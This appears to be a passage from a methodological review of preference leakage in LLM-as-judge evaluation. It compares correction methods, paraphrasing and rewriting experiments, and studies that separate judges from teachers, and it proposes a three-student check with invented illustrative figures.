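Suppose the judge gives the target a 73% chance in every held-out comparison, and half the comparisons are of letters and half of programs. People prefer the target's letters in 50% of comparisons and its programs in 73%. The log-odds of 73% are about 1 and those of 50% are 0, so the shift is about 1 for letters and 0 for programs. A single correction for both would have to match people's overall figure of 61.5%, which gives a shift of about 0.53.

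The table applies both corrections to two new comparisons.

| New comparison | Judge's probability for the target | After the single correction | After the correction by context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 65% | 52% | 41% |
| Program | 60% | 47% | 60% |

The correction by context reverses the verdict on the letter, where the judge was biased, and leaves the verdict on the program unchanged. The single correction is too weak to reverse the letter verdict, and it wrongly reverses the program verdict.

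The method needs human verdicts for every context, as well as the judge's probabilities. With 100 labelled comparisons in a context, the share in which people prefer the target has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-4o and Gemini might each have inflated their own student's win rate by 9 points, which is within that margin, so a team would need several hundred labels per context to detect inflation of that size.

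The correction would fail on a kind of question missing from the labelled set. It could also fail if the developer updated the judge, or if a new student had picked up different habits from the teacher. It also fits the scores to the annotators' preferences, so if those aren't typical of the model's users, the corrected scores won't reflect what those users prefer.

A team that only wants to compare the same two models on similar questions doesn't need the correction, because the labels already show how often people prefer the target and the team can report that figure directly. The correction is useful if the bias carries over to cases without labels, such as later checkpoints of the same student.

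An Error Bias of 7.3 doesn't show that the judge became more accurate. A judge that picks at random makes each kind of error half the time, so its Error Bias is zero. Li and colleagues don't report how often the corrected judge agreed with people.

### Why paraphrasing failed when rewriting worked

Paraphrasing slightly raised GPT-4's Error Bias, yet removing style from students' answers cut the preference leakage score (PLS) for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The two tests have little in common:

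| | Rewriting experiment | Paraphrasing as a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | PLS, the disagreement between two judges | Error Bias, one judge's errors against human verdicts |
| Judges | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4 |
| Models compared | Students of the three judges | GPT-4 or its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca |
| Change to the text | Qwen3 8B removed style, format or wording from the answers | A model reworded prompts or answers |

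The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. Both pairs whose scores fell after rewriting include Gemini. The score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was only 2.3% before rewriting and between 1.9% and 3.3% afterwards, so rewriting had almost nothing to reduce.

Soumik also found that layout affects GPT and Gemini judges differently. He gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If layout had as little effect on GPT-4's verdicts as on GPT-4o's, changing it in the rewriting experiment would hardly have affected them. But GPT-4 may differ from GPT-4o, the rewriting experiment used an older Gemini model, and Soumik's result doesn't cover tone or wording.

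A difference in answer quality seems the more likely explanation. In the main preference leakage experiment, the paired students shared a base model, so style could decide many comparisons. But GPT-4 was much stronger than Vicuna and Alpaca, which can raise even a fair judge's Error Bias. Paraphrasing keeps the content, so it wouldn't remove this part of the measure. The quality gap would also explain why the warning had no effect.

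The human verdicts also apply to the original answers, not the paraphrased ones. If paraphrasing made an answer worse, the judge could be right to reject it and still be counted as wrong. To resolve the conflict, researchers could calculate both measures for the same judges and paraphrased answers, using new human verdicts on the paraphrased text.

### Training with one judge and testing with another

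Choosing a judge from outside the evaluated model's family doesn't prevent preference leakage, because the judge may still be related to the model's teacher. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing judges this way, which is the usual advice.

A stricter rule also keeps the judge separate from the source of the training data. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* to models that rank children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. Gemma 2 9B wrote the 33,052 stories. Llama 3.1 8B scored them from 1 to 5 for training, and Yi 1.5 9B scored them for the final test. The team never used Yi's scores to train, tune or select a model.

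They kept the 17,965 stories with valid scores from both judges and tested the rankers on requests that hadn't appeared in training. The measure, nDCG@5, compares the top five stories in each ranking with the best possible five according to Yi, and has a maximum of 1.

| Ranking method | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Ranker trained on Llama's scores | 0.577 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.615 |
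| Llama's scores used directly | 0.689 |
| Another ranker, distilled from the trained one | 0.771 |

The distilled ranker scored well with Yi, a judge that had no part in its training, which is better evidence than a high score from Llama would have been. But the study doesn't show how much leakage using a separate judge prevented, because Yi was the only judge. Scoring the same rankings with Llama as well would have shown how much larger the gains look when the judge also had a part in training the ranker.

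The figures also conflict. The distilled ranker beats random order by 0.200 in the main results but by 0.384 in the significance tests, which are supposed to use the same data. Nahhas and colleagues also describe this ranker in one place as an off-the-shelf model with no training on their stories. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to separate the roles than as a measure of the ranker's quality.

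### Leaving out related families

Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, used a panel of judges from outside the teachers' and student's model families: Gemini Flash Lite, Nemotron 550B and Mistral Small 119B. He trained Qwen3 0.6B to summarise and label news articles on a laptop. One set of students learned from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, another from Llama 3.1 8B, and a single student from GPT-OSS 120B through a commercial service.

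The panel checked each summary against the full article, not the teacher's version. This avoids a problem in the dental-coaching study, where a judge could reward resemblance to the teacher's answer. On a checklist of eight qualities, summaries by the DeepSeek students passed 75.1% of checks on average, compared with 56.9% for the Llama students and 56.3% for the untrained model. Each judge individually also rated the DeepSeek students well above the Llama students.

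All three unrelated judges confirm the 18-point gap, so it is hard to attribute to preference leakage. It is also close to the gap of about 20 points between the teachers' own summaries. But the panel included no related judge, so the study doesn't show whether one would have given different results.

To check the panel, Chaganti paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and the judges rated none of them faithful. The judges therefore notice gross errors, but they might still miss a single invented detail or share a bias. The study has no human verdicts for comparison, and Chaganti suggests adding them for about 50 items.

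### Changing the model that writes the questions

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Preference Leakage*, directly compares a related and an unrelated model. It studies the evaluation of long reports with citations. Its pipeline uses a language model to write questions and answers from source documents, then measures how many of the questions each report answers.

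The team applied it to 59 systems from a shared task in which research groups submitted report writers. Ten of these systems used Llama to draft questions and answers of their own before writing. When Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the test questions, the ten systems formed a separate cluster with inflated scores. The cluster disappeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions. The ranking also came closer to the one based on human-written questions, with Kendall's τ rising from 0.319 to 0.734. (This measure is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.)

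*DoGMaTiQ* credits both the change of model family and the grounding of questions in source documents. However, the Llama version grounded its questions in the same way, so grounding alone didn't prevent the inflation. Changing the family might have been enough on its own, but *DoGMaTiQ* didn't test Claude without the documents. Claude may also write better questions, which would improve the ranking even without any related systems.

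The advantage was smaller when people both wrote the questions and did the scoring for the reference ranking. Kendall's τ was then 0.505 for both versions. Claude's clearest advantage was on a variant that gives more weight to the top places, at 0.383 against 0.287. The experiment also has no teacher or student, so it supports separating related models in general but doesn't test preference leakage.

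### Different names don't guarantee independence

Developers can't separate the teacher from the judge unless they know the teacher, and they often can't know it for models trained on web text or mixed datasets. A relation can also be hard to see from the models' names. The DeepSeek teacher in Chaganti's study is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, so a Llama judge would be related to both 8-billion-parameter teachers. His panel would be less independent than it appears if, for instance, NVIDIA had trained Nemotron on DeepSeek's text.

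Even judges with no known relation may have learned from the same sources. Nahhas and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Yi probably share pre-training data. They argue that this isn't enough to make the judges agree, because the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.046 on one outside collection of stories. But the correlation was 0.653 on another collection, about moral choices. Neither figure shows whether the judges make the same mistakes, because checking that would require human ratings.

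Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but the result still depends on which judges are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a panel balanced across four model families with a different panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. Their panel matched the human verdict in only 57.1% of the comparisons on which two annotators agreed, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

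### A check that a team can run

A team with a small budget for human labels can measure the bias in its own pipeline by training three students from the same base model: one on teacher A's answers, one on teacher B's, and one on data from neither. Models A and B then judge every pair of students, and people judge a random subset of the same answers.

The table shows invented results for a case where people consider all three students equally good. Each figure is the win rate of the first student named.

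| Students compared | People | Model A judging | Model B judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's against B's | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| A's against the third | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| B's against the third | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The two judges differ by 18 points on A's student against B's, but this row alone doesn't show how much each judge contributes.

The third student lets us divide the gap. Against that student, A gives its own student 8 points more than B does, and B gives its own student 10 points more than A does. We need the human verdicts to tell whether A overrates its student or B underrates it. If people had also given A's student 58% against the third, A would have been right and B too harsh.

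Comparisons with the third student can also show whether a judge gives one student's style low scores in general. If A scored B's student well below the human judges' figure even against the third student, part of the gap in the first row would come from this general tendency and not from A favouring its own student. Gemini's low scores for Llama's student may be an example.

It would help to add a judge related to neither teacher, which can replace the related judges if it agrees with people. It would also help to have the judges compare the teachers' own answers, which shows how much the judges disagree before any training.

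The human subset needs to be larger than the 100 questions Li and colleagues used. If a judge and the annotators disagree on 30% of comparisons, the team needs about 460 labelled comparisons per pair of students to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. The team should also train each student more than once. Over three runs, Chaganti's DeepSeek students varied by less than 2 points on summaries but by almost 18 on labels.
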